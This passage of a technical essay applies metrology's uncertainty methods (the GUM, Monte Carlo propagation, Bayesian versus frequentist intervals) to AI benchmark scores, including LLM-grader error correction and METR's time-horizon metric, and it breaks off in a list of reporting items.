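Experts can audit a grader much as they would an answer key, by labelling a sample of answers themselves and comparing the grader's verdicts with their own. This gives two error rates for a formula that corrects the score. Because the formula contains a division, the law of propagation only approximates the corrected score's uncertainty. For pass rates close to 100%, the resulting interval can extend above 100%.

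### The correction and its budget

Suppose that a language model marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the share of answers that the grader passes is, on average,

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The last term counts the bad answers that it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

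θ = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where it converts the share of positive tests into the share of people who have a disease. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often.

Suppose that the grader passes 94% of 141 responses, about the rate on AILuminate, so p has a standard uncertainty of 2 points. People have also labelled about 120 good answers and 55 bad ones, which give a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, with standard uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.04. The corrected pass rate is 0.84/0.85, or 98.8%. The law of propagation gives the following budget. (The GUM's "sensitivity coefficient" has nothing to do with the grader's sensitivity.)

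| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1/J = 1.18 | 2.4 points |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.02 | −θ/J = −1.16 | 2.3 points |
| Grader's specificity | 0.90 | 0.04 | (1 − θ)/J = 0.014 | 0.06 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 0.988 | | | 3.3 points |

The specificity has the largest uncertainty of the three inputs but contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty of the corrected pass rate, because hardly any of the answers are bad. It would contribute 2.4 points if the true pass rate were 50%. In this example, the evaluator should spend her labelling budget on good answers.

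The 95% interval runs from 92.3% to 105.3%. The part above 100% is meaningless because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

### How the correction fails with a poor grader

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. An uncertainty of 2 points in the observed rate grows to 2.4 points when J is 0.85, but to 21 points when J is 0.094. The J of 0.094 comes from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which tested the correction on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare the corrected rates with the true ones.

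Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two larger ones, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded them. The graders saw the reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated the graders' error rates on a third of the questions, tested the corrections on the rest, and resampled both parts 10,000 times to get intervals. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

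| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with error rates measured on Qwen's answers only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

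Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves labelling costs, and in biology it produced a large gap in the wrong direction. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's good answers and only 75% of Gemma's. This is another case of a grader treating systems differently, as on MT-Bench. If Δ is the grader's error rate on Gemma minus its rate on Qwen, reusing Qwen's rates shifts Gemma's corrected accuracy by

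[θ × Δsensitivity − (1 − θ) × Δspecificity]/J

where θ is Gemma's true accuracy and J is the value measured on Qwen. With the biology figures, the shift is −46 points. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and the corrected figure was 24.4%, so this one mismatch accounts for most of the error.

Separate error rates remove that bias, but J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.094, with an interval that included zero. As a result, the interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy ran from 0 to 100%.

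PPI++ starts from the human-graded accuracy on the labelled answers. It adds the difference between the grader's pass rates on the test answers and on the labelled answers, multiplied by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse. With a useless grader, it uses only the human labels, so the estimate stays stable. It did best in Fiedler's study, although its biology interval missed the true gap. The labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma, and with such a poor grader, PPI++ relied almost entirely on them.

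Fiedler advises evaluators to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and to distrust shared error rates when J differs between models. This check isn't enough. In the mathematics results, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. The uncorrected gap between models can also be accurate by chance. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' scores by similar amounts, so the uncorrected gap was +2.5 points and the true gap was +2.6.

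A grader with a J of 0.85 is far from these extremes, so the correction in the worked example is reasonable if people labelled answers from the system under test. If they labelled another system's answers, the evaluator needs to add a component for the possible difference in the grader's error rates between the two systems. A difference of 3 points in sensitivity would move the corrected rate by about 3.5 points, which is more than the total standard uncertainty in the budget.

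### Monte Carlo propagation, step by step

In 2008 JCGM published JCGM 101, a supplement to the GUM that replaces the derivatives with random draws. For the corrected pass rate, the method works as follows.

1. Assign a probability distribution to each input. An input known only by its limits gets a rectangular distribution, and one with an estimate and a standard uncertainty gets a normal distribution. The mean of a few readings gets a t-distribution. Inputs that depend on one another need a joint distribution. Here all three inputs are independent and normal.
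2. Draw one value for each input, say an observed rate of 0.955, a sensitivity of 0.938 and a specificity of 0.921.
3. Put the values into the measurement model. These give 0.876/0.859, or 102.0%.
4. Repeat the draw many times. A million is a common choice.
5. Summarise the results. Their mean is the estimate, their standard deviation is the standard uncertainty, and the values that cut off 2.5% at each end form a 95% interval. For a lopsided distribution, the evaluator may prefer the shortest interval that contains 95% of the results.
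6. Check that the answer has settled. JCGM's adaptive procedure runs blocks of at least 10,000 draws and compares the blocks. It stops when twice the standard error of each reported number is smaller than half a unit in the last digit that matters.

If the evaluator wants to report the 3.3 points to two digits, the tolerance in the last step is 0.05 points, and she needs roughly 130,000 draws. A laptop runs them in a fraction of a second.

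The simulation gives a mean of 98.9%, a standard deviation of 3.3 points and an interval from 92.5% to 105.5%. JCGM also recommends Monte Carlo as a check on the law of propagation, and here the endpoints of the two intervals differ by about 0.2 points. That difference is acceptable if the uncertainty is stated to one significant digit but not two. The simulation adds little because J is large and fairly well known, which makes the model nearly linear over the relevant range.

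It also does not remove the impossible values. About 36% of the draws give a corrected pass rate above 100%. This happens whenever the drawn pass rate is higher than the drawn sensitivity, because a grader that passes 94% of good answers cannot, on average, pass 96% of any set. Using distributions that keep each input between 0 and 1 would not help, because the drawn pass rate could still exceed the drawn sensitivity.

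### Keeping the rate at or below 100%

An evaluator can handle the limit in at least three ways, all of which give the interval about the same lower end.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Law of propagation | 98.8% | 92.3 to 105.3% |
| Monte Carlo, plain draws | 98.9% | 92.5 to 105.5% |
| Monte Carlo, interval cut off at 100% | 98.9% | 92.5 to 100% |
| Bayesian model, all true rates equally likely beforehand | 96.9% | 91.9 to 99.9% |
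| Interval built for proportions | 98.8% | 91.1 to 100% |

Cutting the interval off at 100% is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't reduce coverage because the true rate can't be above 100%. But the result can mislead when most of the interval lies above that limit. If the grader had passed 99% of the responses, the corrected rate would be 104.7%, with an interval from 99.5% to 109.9%, and cutting it off would leave 99.5% to 100%. That interval is narrow because the observed rate is too high to fit the estimated sensitivity comfortably, not because the measurement is precise, so the evaluator should suspect the sensitivity estimate.

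A Bayesian model includes the limit from the start. The evaluator states how plausible she found each true rate between 0 and 100% before the test, then updates this with the observed rate and the labelled answers. If she considered all rates equally plausible, the result is almost the same as discarding every draw above 100%. The estimate drops by 2 points because only high draws are removed. For the 99% pass rate, 97% of the draws would be removed, and the shortest interval would run from 97.4% to 100%, which is more believable than the cut-off version. However, the answer depends on the starting assumption, so an evaluator who knew that earlier versions of the system had pass rates near 99% could defend a higher estimate.

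Intervals built for proportions need no such assumption. The evaluator tries each true rate from 0% to 100% and keeps those for which the observed 94% would be unsurprising, so the interval cannot include impossible rates. If the true rate were 100%, she would expect the grader to pass 95%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so she keeps 100%. If it were 91%, she would expect 87.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and 94% is just far enough from that to exclude 91%. Lang and Reiczigel published another adjusted interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction in 2014. These methods start from counts and have no natural place for a component that rests on judgement, so the Bayesian model is the better choice for an evaluator who has such components.

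If the score will feed into another calculation, the evaluator should pass on the unaltered draws, including those above 100%. Setting every draw above 100% to 100% lowers the mean from 98.9% to 98.0%. An average over ten benchmarks would inherit a similar bias from each high score, and adding more benchmarks would not remove it.

### An amendment for curved models

The GUM's main text calculates the estimate of the measurand by putting the best estimates of the inputs into the model. For a curved model, this differs from the mean that Monte Carlo gives. In July 2025 JCGM drafted an amendment to deal with the difference, and ISO/IEC issued it in 2026. Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, call it the first amendment in thirty years. The new note says that when the curvature matters and the inputs are independent and normal,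 the analyst should add to the estimate

½ Σ (∂²f/∂xᵢ²) u²(xᵢ)

which is half the second derivative for each input times its squared standard uncertainty.

Suppose that an AI model completes a task in 80% of attempts, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05, and a company wants to know the chance of five successes in a row. If the attempts are independent, the measurement model is f(p) = p⁵, and substituting p = 0.8 gives 0.328. The second derivative is 20p³, or 10.24, so the second-order correction adds ½ × 10.24 × 0.0025 = 0.013, and the estimate becomes 0.340. The correction is positive because raising p to 0.85 increases the chance to 0.444, while lowering p to 0.75 reduces it by a smaller amount, to 0.237. The average of these two values is also 0.340.

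The older text already had a correction for the *uncertainty* of a curved model, which here raises it from 0.102 to 0.106. It also corrected the estimate in some of its examples. Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, says the inconsistency is that the main text does not mention correcting the estimate. The new term is 0.05 points for the corrected pass rate and zero for the gauge block, whose length therefore stays the same.

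Curvature can matter far more than this. Bich and Pennecchi give the example X₁² + X₂², where both inputs are estimated at zero with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. All the first derivatives are zero, so the ordinary law gives an estimate of 0 with an uncertainty of 0. Including the higher-order terms gives 0.00005 for both the estimate and the uncertainty, which agrees with Monte Carlo.

Bich explains that 0.8⁵ is no longer the best estimate of p⁵ because the distribution of p⁵ is lopsided, so its mean, median and most probable value differ. In the example they are 0.340, 0.328 and 0.302. The GUM reports means because means and standard deviations can be carried into further calculations, although Bich accepts that the most probable value may be closer to the truth.

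A statistician who rejects degrees of belief would correct in the opposite direction. If repeated estimates of p scatter around a true value of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their fifth powers are on average 0.013 too high, so she would subtract 0.013 and report 0.315. Which correction is right depends on what probability means, which is also the subject of the wider dispute over the GUM. The company wants the probability that its next five attempts all succeed, which is 0.340 if the normal curve describes what it knows about p. The interval from 0.17 to 0.58 matters more to its decision than the choice among these estimates.

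### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a metric with a more complicated formula. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

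chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with β = 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR (2026) computes intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws task families from the suite with replacement, as many as the suite contains, then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts within each task. It then refits the curve and records the horizon. The spread of horizons over many rounds gives the interval. Drawing families first allows for the correlation between related tasks, as the earlier adjustment for grouped questions does.

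The procedure resembles the Monte Carlo method in JCGM 101, except that it draws from the observed data rather than from distributions an analyst has assigned. It therefore cannot include Type B information.

In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The lower end is less than half the estimate, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Using half the interval's width as a single "plus or minus" would give 12 ± about 30 hours, which would make the lower end negative. The interval is lopsided because few of the tasks are very long and none takes a person more than 30 hours, so the data can rule out a short horizon much better than a long one.

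Newer models have made the problem worse. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described model capabilities as getting harder to measure.

METR has also published something close to an uncertainty budget for the horizon, based on its results up to Claude Opus 4.6.

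| Source | In the interval? | Effect on recent models' 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in both directions |
| Shape of the fitted curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in the human times | No | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
| Leaving out public tasks | No | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |

Because of the curve's shape, better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted slope shallow, which stretched the curve at the long end. When METR tested several curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fit, a version with one common slope for all models did best.

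The human times are imprecise too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

Three of these four entries would lower the estimate, so the GUM's rule on recognised systematic effects would suggest a correction. Applying METR's 30% for errors in the human times would reduce 12 hours to 8.4. But the entries overlap, so applying them all would count some effects twice. In a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) also calculated that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Because the direction of the net correction is uncertain, leaving the estimate unchanged and widening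 the interval is more defensible than correcting for only one effect.

How much to widen the interval depends on whether the errors in human times are independent. According to ErnestScribbler, including the uncertainty in each task's time widens intervals by only 14%, because independent errors partly cancel across the suite. But a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error could arise if METR's contractors were all slower than the experts readers have in mind.

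Equal ratios between time horizons can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

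The doubling time of horizons is better established than any single horizon. It changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would make the doubling time wrong too. For example, if METR gave the longer, harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easier ones.

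## The attempt to rewrite the GUM on Bayesian lines

An uncertainty budget for a benchmark score might include 1.4 points calculated from repeated runs and 1.15 points that the evaluator estimated by judgment for errors in the answer key. The 1.4 points describe how much the score would scatter over many repetitions, while the 1.15 points describe the evaluator's belief about an error that is the same in every run. The GUM squares both figures and adds them as though they were the same kind of quantity.

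In *Revision of the Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, a 2013 presentation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Cox and Harris describe the GUM as mainly frequentist, with a Bayesian element added only to avoid a difficulty. The JCGM spent several years on a new version that would treat every uncertainty as a degree of belief. Laboratories rejected it in 2015, and the argument later moved to the definition of uncertainty.

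### What a 95% interval promises

CCT (2014), a talk to the international Consultative Committee for Thermometry, used a coin to explain the frequentist and Bayesian views of probability. People asked for the chance of heads before a toss usually answer 50%, and they give the same answer when the coin has landed but is hidden under a hand. A strict frequentist accepts only the first answer, because frequentist probability is the share of heads in a long series of tosses, and the hidden coin is no longer random. A Bayesian accepts both, because Bayesian probability expresses what a person knows.

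A model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark, like the hidden coin, has one value that nobody knows. Earlier, five runs gave a 95% interval from 70.2% to 74.2%. To a frequentist, the 95% describes only the procedure, which would capture the accuracy in about 95 of 100 repetitions. This particular interval either contains the accuracy or doesn't. To a Bayesian, the accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, given the five scores. Most readers interpret any published interval in the Bayesian sense, whichever method produced it.

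The Bayesian statement needs a prior, which describes what the evaluator believed before the test. Bayes' theorem, which both schools accept, combines the prior with the data. Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, give the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects 80% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 80 sick and 990 healthy ones test positive, so 7.5% of the positives have the disease. Frequentists accept this calculation because the prior of 1% is a frequency, but they object when the prior describes belief about a constant, such as the share of wrong answers in one benchmark's key.

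### The draft of December 2014

The 2008 supplement on Monte Carlo simulation had already moved towards the Bayesian view by assigning a probability distribution to every input, including those estimated from repeated readings. The supplement and the GUM could therefore give different standard uncertainties for the same readings, which Cox and Harris call the main reason for revising the GUM. Walter Bich, who convenes the JCGM working group responsible for the guide, announced the revision in 2012 with Maurice Cox and other colleagues. Respondents to an online survey that year complained both that the GUM was too difficult and that it was simple and old-fashioned.

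In the planned revision, analysts would evaluate both Type A and Type B components as distributions that describe their knowledge. The revision would drop degrees of freedom and the Welch–Satterthwaite formula. An analyst would use a coverage factor of 2 when the result was roughly normal. If she knew little about the shape of the distribution, she would use 3 for a symmetric one and 4.5 otherwise, or run a simulation to avoid such wide intervals.

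JCGM sent a committee draft to its eight member organisations and the national laboratories in December 2014. The draft received more than 1,000 comments, and the response was largely negative, according to Imai (2016), in *JCGMにおけるGUM及びVIMの改訂に向けてのTime Schedule*, a Japanese presentation on the committee's plans. Critics wrote that the existing guide was good enough and people were used to it. They also complained that the draft didn't explain the transition well, had few examples, and would require industry to spend money and staff time. A few supporters liked its wider scope, and some reviewers suggested publishing it as a supplement.

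According to Meija in *Guides in Metrology*, the opponents included the national metrology institutes of the United States, Germany, Canada and France, along with ISO and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Besides the cost, some reviewers pointed out that the new method could fail when laboratories have to use very small samples.

The working group suspended the revision in 2015 and later chose to extend the GUM in parts, leaving the old text in force. ILAC, the international cooperation of laboratory accreditation bodies, announced that the planned supplement on measurement models had become Part 6. Reviewers had welcomed a separate collection of examples, and JCGM circulated the final draft of one, as Part 5, in December 2025. Keeping the old text spared laboratories from changing their procedures but left the original inconsistency in place.

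### Why three runs have no finite uncertainty

The technical problem comes from the GUM's formula for the standard uncertainty of an average. For N readings from a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the formula is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the readings.

The draft instead started from an "uninformative" prior, meant to represent complete ignorance of both quantities. Bayes' theorem then gives a t-distribution for the unknown mean, centred on the average of the readings, with scale s/√N and N − 1 degrees of freedom. The variance of a standard t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom is ν/(ν − 2). Substituting N − 1 for ν and taking the square root gives

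u = √((N − 1)/(N − 3)) × s/√N

The formula therefore multiplies the GUM's standard uncertainty by the first square root.

| Readings | Increase in standard uncertainty | Half-width of 95% interval, as a multiple of s/√N (both methods) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Infinite | 4.30 |
| 4 | 1.73 times | 3.18 |
| 5 | 1.41 times | 2.78 |
| 6 | 1.29 times | 2.57 |
| 10 | 1.13 times | 2.26 |
| 30 | 1.04 times | 2.05 |

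With three readings, the tails of the t-distribution are so wide that its variance is infinite. The 95% interval is still finite because it excludes the extreme tails. Both methods take the interval from this t-distribution, so they give the same interval even though their standard uncertainties differ.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model three times and gets scores of 71, 73 and 75%. The GUM's standard uncertainty is 1.15 points, and the GUM and the draft both give a 95% interval of 73 ± 5.0%. Under the draft, however, the standard uncertainty in her budget would be infinite, and so would the combined uncertainty calculated from it using the law of propagation. Cox and Harris regard at least four readings as good practice and recommend using historical information when fewer are available.

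An AI evaluator who has kept the result for each question can often avoid the problem without running the model again. In the earlier example of 198 questions, three overall scores give two degrees of freedom. Estimating the run variance from the individual questions gives about 180, which lowers the Bayesian factor to 1.006. This method doesn't work for three graders or three harnesses, because more questions don't add graders or harnesses.

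### The case for consistency

Bich, Cox and Harris argue that using one meaning of probability makes the whole method simpler. For every input, the analyst gathers what she knows, assigns a distribution, and uses its standard deviation. If the model is complicated, she can use the same distributions in a simulation. She doesn't have to explain how a frequency can be added to a belief, because she treats both as beliefs.

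The Bayesian approach also handles doubt about a judged uncertainty better. The GUM expresses such doubt by assigning degrees of freedom to the judgement, a practice Cox and Harris call artificial. In the example of wrong answers in the answer key, this gave an evaluator who half-trusted her limits of 0 and 4 points an absurd interval of ±4.9 points. A Bayesian would give the limits themselves a distribution. If each limit could independently be wrong by up to 1 point in either direction, the standard uncertainty would rise from 1.15 to about 1.25 points. The interval would reflect her doubt without extending far beyond what she considers possible.

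For AI scores, the most important reason to use Bayesian probability is that many of the largest errors occur only once. A benchmark has one answer key, and its makers chose its questions once. Readers want to know how likely it is that *this* score is misleading, and a probability that describes only repeatable events doesn't cover these one-time errors.

### The case for long-run success

Willink and White would judge a method by how often its intervals contain the true value. Their example is a manufacturer of 200-gram packets of biscuits, who sets the filling machine a little higher to allow for errors in weighing. The manufacturer gives away biscuits if the laboratory overstates the uncertainty, and risks prosecution if the laboratory understates it. A method's logical consistency prevents neither outcome if the stated uncertainty is wrong. A company that accepts an AI system only when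 its score is safely above a threshold faces the same trade-off.

The Bayesian draft's intervals can be too wide when an evaluator combines several small samples. Suppose she estimates the effects of prompts and graders from four of each, and s/√N is 1 point for each effect. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives six degrees of freedom and a 95% interval of ±3.5 points, while combining the two Bayesian t-distributions gives ±4.6 points. If prompts and graders really have equal spreads, the wider interval contains the true value about 98% of the time, so it is about a third wider than 95% coverage requires.

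Frequentist and Bayesian intervals conflict more sharply when the evaluator knows the sign of an effect. Suppose that contamination can only raise a score, and that a test with a standard uncertainty of 2 points estimates the gain at −3 points. The frequentist 68% interval runs from −5 to −1, so it cannot contain the true gain, although intervals computed this way do contain it in 68% of tests. A Bayesian who considers all positive gains equally plausible gets an interval above zero. But if the true gain is practically zero, the central 68% Bayesian interval will miss it almost every time.

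Mana and Palmisano (2014), in *Interval estimations in metrology*, reply that this check holds the wrong quantity constant. Frequentists fix the true value and vary the measured one, whereas a Bayesian interval's stated success rate applies across all the true values that could have produced the same measurement. In simulations that fixed the measurement, the Bayesian intervals succeeded at the stated rate. The reply is correct, but the rate depends on the prior matching the range of true values that evaluators encounter. A prior for contamination that gives almost no weight to gains near zero poorly describes a field in which some benchmarks are clean.

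Robin Willink later argued in *On revision of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (2022) that the Bayesian revision contained a contradiction, and he restated the proof in *Paradox?* (2024). He disputes the premise that any set of information about a quantity corresponds to one probability distribution.

1. Two separate sets of information about X have densities f₁(x) and f₂(x). Combining them gives a density proportional to f₁(x)f₂(x).
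2. The measurand is Y, a function of X. Changing from X to Y multiplies a density by |dx/dy|.
3. Combining first and then changing to Y gives f₁f₂|dx/dy|.
4. Changing each density to Y first and then combining them gives f₁f₂|dx/dy|².

The results differ unless the function is a straight line. For example, two independent sources might each put an AI agent's time horizon between 1 and 4 hours, with all values equally likely. If an analyst combines them in hours, the median is 2.5 hours. If she first converts the same information to logarithms, it is 2.9 hours.

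Willink concludes that a distribution can express a frequency or a personal belief, but not objective "information". A Bayesian can resolve the contradiction by noting that each density already contains a prior, so multiplying the two counts it twice. If both sources started from the same prior, dividing the product by it once gives 2.5 hours on either scale. But the analyst must then state the prior, so she can no longer claim that the distribution came from the information alone. Willink's argument therefore undermines the 2008 supplement's description of its method much more than it undermines an evaluator who openly states her beliefs.

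He also offers a frequentist reading of Type B evaluation. In his view, the experts who wrote INC-1 in 1980 meant the variance of an imagined population of measurement errors, from which the actual error is one draw. The evaluator would treat her answer key as one of many that benchmark makers could have produced with similar care. This reading makes the GUM consistent without degrees of belief, although the evaluator still has to imagine the population.

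### Using what is already known about the spread

Small samples cause trouble largely because the analysis ignores what is known beyond the sample itself. An evaluator who has tested similar models knows roughly how much their scores vary between runs, and a laboratory knows roughly how much its instruments' readings vary. Maurice Cox, who had argued for the revision, later worked with the statistician Anthony O'Hagan on priors that include this knowledge. *Comparison of recent estimators of uncertainty on the mean* (Pernot and Berthet, 2022) describes a mildly informative prior that in effect adds four imaginary readings with the expected spread, and a strongly informative one that adds nine.

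With the mild prior, the estimated variance becomes

v* = (3v + (N − 1)s²)/(N + 2)

where v is the variance expected beforehand. The result is a t-distribution with N + 2 degrees of freedom and a scale of √(v*/N). The strong prior replaces the 3 with 8 and N + 2 with N + 7. Applied to the scores of 71, 73 and 75%, with an expected standard deviation of 1.8 points from comparable models, the methods give these results.

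| Method | Uncertainty of the average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current GUM | 1.2 points | 73 ± 5.0% |
| Uninformative prior | Infinite | 73 ± 5.0% |
| Mildly informative prior | 1.4 points | 73 ± 2.8% |
| Strongly informative prior | 1.2 points | 73 ± 2.4% |
| Characteristic uncertainty | 2.5 points | 73 ± 5.0% |

The last row shows the *characteristic uncertainty*, a different proposal by Cox and O'Hagan. It is a quarter of the full width of the 95% interval, so the estimate plus or minus twice this value always covers 95%. They pair it with the median instead of the mean. It is finite even for two readings. The two schools agree on it for simple repeated readings because they agree on the interval. Analysts would combine characteristic uncertainties by the usual root sum of squares, although this is only approximate. In the example of four prompts and four graders, this method gives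 ±4.5 points, close to the full Bayesian answer and wider than the GUM's ±3.5.

Pernot and Berthet compared these methods in simulations of 10,000 samples. The table shows how often each method came close to the correct uncertainty when the readings were normally distributed.

| Method | Within 20%, 4 readings | Too small, 4 readings | Within 20%, 40 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current GUM | 33% | 60% | 89% |
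| Uninformative prior | 18% | 19% | 89% |
| Mildly informative prior | 56% | 19% | 92% |
| Strongly informative prior | 82% | 19% | 95% |
| Characteristic uncertainty | 21% | 24% | 89% |

The GUM's formula gives too small an uncertainty in 60% of small samples. But its squared uncertainties average to the correct variance, which is useful in a method that adds variances. With the uninformative prior, the root mean square uncertainty is 74% too large. Informative priors did best by far, but the simulation gave them exactly the right spread to expect. If a new model's scores vary twice as much as those of its predecessors, the strong prior with three runs will typically give a standard uncertainty about 30% too small.

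For most AI evaluations, the mild prior is a good choice when records of comparable models exist. Without such records, the GUM's old formula with its degrees of freedom is more practical than the uninformative prior, because it gives a finite uncertainty for three runs and an interval as cautious as the prior's.

### Is uncertainty a parameter or a doubt?

The third edition of the metrology vocabulary defines measurement uncertainty as a non-negative parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values attributed to a measurand. The working group on the GUM began discussing a replacement for this definition in 2021. Part 1 of the GUM described uncertainty as doubt in 2023, and JCGM then proposed a similar definition for the vocabulary's fourth edition, "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to a note, a probability distribution can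 describe this doubt in full.

JCGM presented the proposal in a webinar on 2 July 2025. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025) reported more than 2,000 participants across three platforms, but JCGM later put the number at about 900. About 450 answered a poll, and two-thirds of them favoured the change. Half also wanted more justification before forming an opinion, so the poll was weak evidence of support. The webinar's background paper had said that the working groups on the GUM and the vocabulary agreed on the definition. According to the minutes of JCGM's January 2026 meeting, the groups had agreed on ten related entries but not on this one.

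In December 2025, six members of the vocabulary group published a reply in *Metrologia*, *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025). They object that the new definition turns a mathematical quantity into a psychological one, and ask whether metrologists would write their budgets as lists of doubts for a psychologist to analyse. They also reject the reference to a true value, which was deliberately kept out of the GUM's original definition. They would broaden the old wording from "parameter" to "mathematical entity", to cover whole distributions and results with several components.

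This dispute only partly overlaps with the one from 2014. Mari and colleagues accept that analysts use degrees of belief to evaluate uncertainty, but deny that the uncertainty is the belief itself. A Bayesian could accept their definition without changing anything in a budget.

Their remaining objection matters more for AI. They argue that the new definition assumes a measurand has one value, whereas most everyday measurands are too loosely specified for that. "Accuracy on MMLU" has a range of values until someone states which prompts are admissible. Under the new definition, an evaluator must narrow the measurand or define an average before she can describe doubt about its value. That is good practice anyway, but Mari and colleagues are right that she will sometimes be unable to do it, and a definition of uncertainty should still apply when she can't.

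The vocabulary group kept the old definition of uncertainty in its third draft. In January 2026, JCGM decided to send that draft to its members for a vote, accepting only editorial changes and saving technical comments for a later edition. ISO/IEC scheduled the vote for 21 April to 14 July 2026 and lists the fourth edition as not yet published. If the members approve the draft, that edition will define uncertainty as a parameter, while Part 1 of the GUM describes it as doubt.

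The working group on the GUM has also started to look at AI. At a workshop in November 2025, it heard four presentations from national laboratories and concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need shared terminology. It also considered uncertainty in AI classification a relevant subject.

### Which AI scores depend on the choice

For many benchmark scores, Bayesian and frequentist methods give nearly the same uncertainty. For the uncertainty from the choice of 198 questions, the Bayesian factor is 1.005. The judged uncertainty of 1.15 points for a faulty answer key is also the same whether the evaluator treats it as her belief or as the spread of an imagined population of keys. A strict frequentist who rejects that imagined population would leave the component out, which changes the total far more than any choice of formula.

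The choice matters when a large component is estimated from only a few graders, prompts or harnesses. Suppose the choice of questions contributes 2.5 points and the average over five harnesses contributes 1.5 points under the GUM, giving a combined standard uncertainty of 2.9 points. With an uninformative prior, the harness contribution rises to 2.1 points and the total to 3.3, and with only three harnesses the total would be infinite.

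The schools can also disagree when the score is close to a limit or the measurement model is strongly curved, as in the corrected pass rate near 100% and the chance of five successes in a row. The estimate can then change as well as its uncertainty, so an evaluator should publish the prior with the result. For components based on small samples, she should publish the number of graders, prompts or harnesses and the standard deviation among them, so that readers can recalculate the uncertainty by the method they prefer.

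## How AI developers and evaluators state uncertainty

A reader can recalculate an uncertainty only if the evaluator has published the numbers used to calculate it. Clause 7 of the GUM lists what a metrology laboratory should publish. AI evaluators publish some of these items, and official guidance on AI evaluation has less extensive reporting recommendations than the GUM.

### What a metrology report contains

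JCGM advises laboratories to err on the side of too much information. As a test, a laboratory can ask whether someone could update its result if new data appeared. For an AI score, the new data might be a corrected answer key or a better estimate of how much harnesses differ. A detailed report therefore gives:

- a full description of the measurand
- the value and its uncertainty, with units
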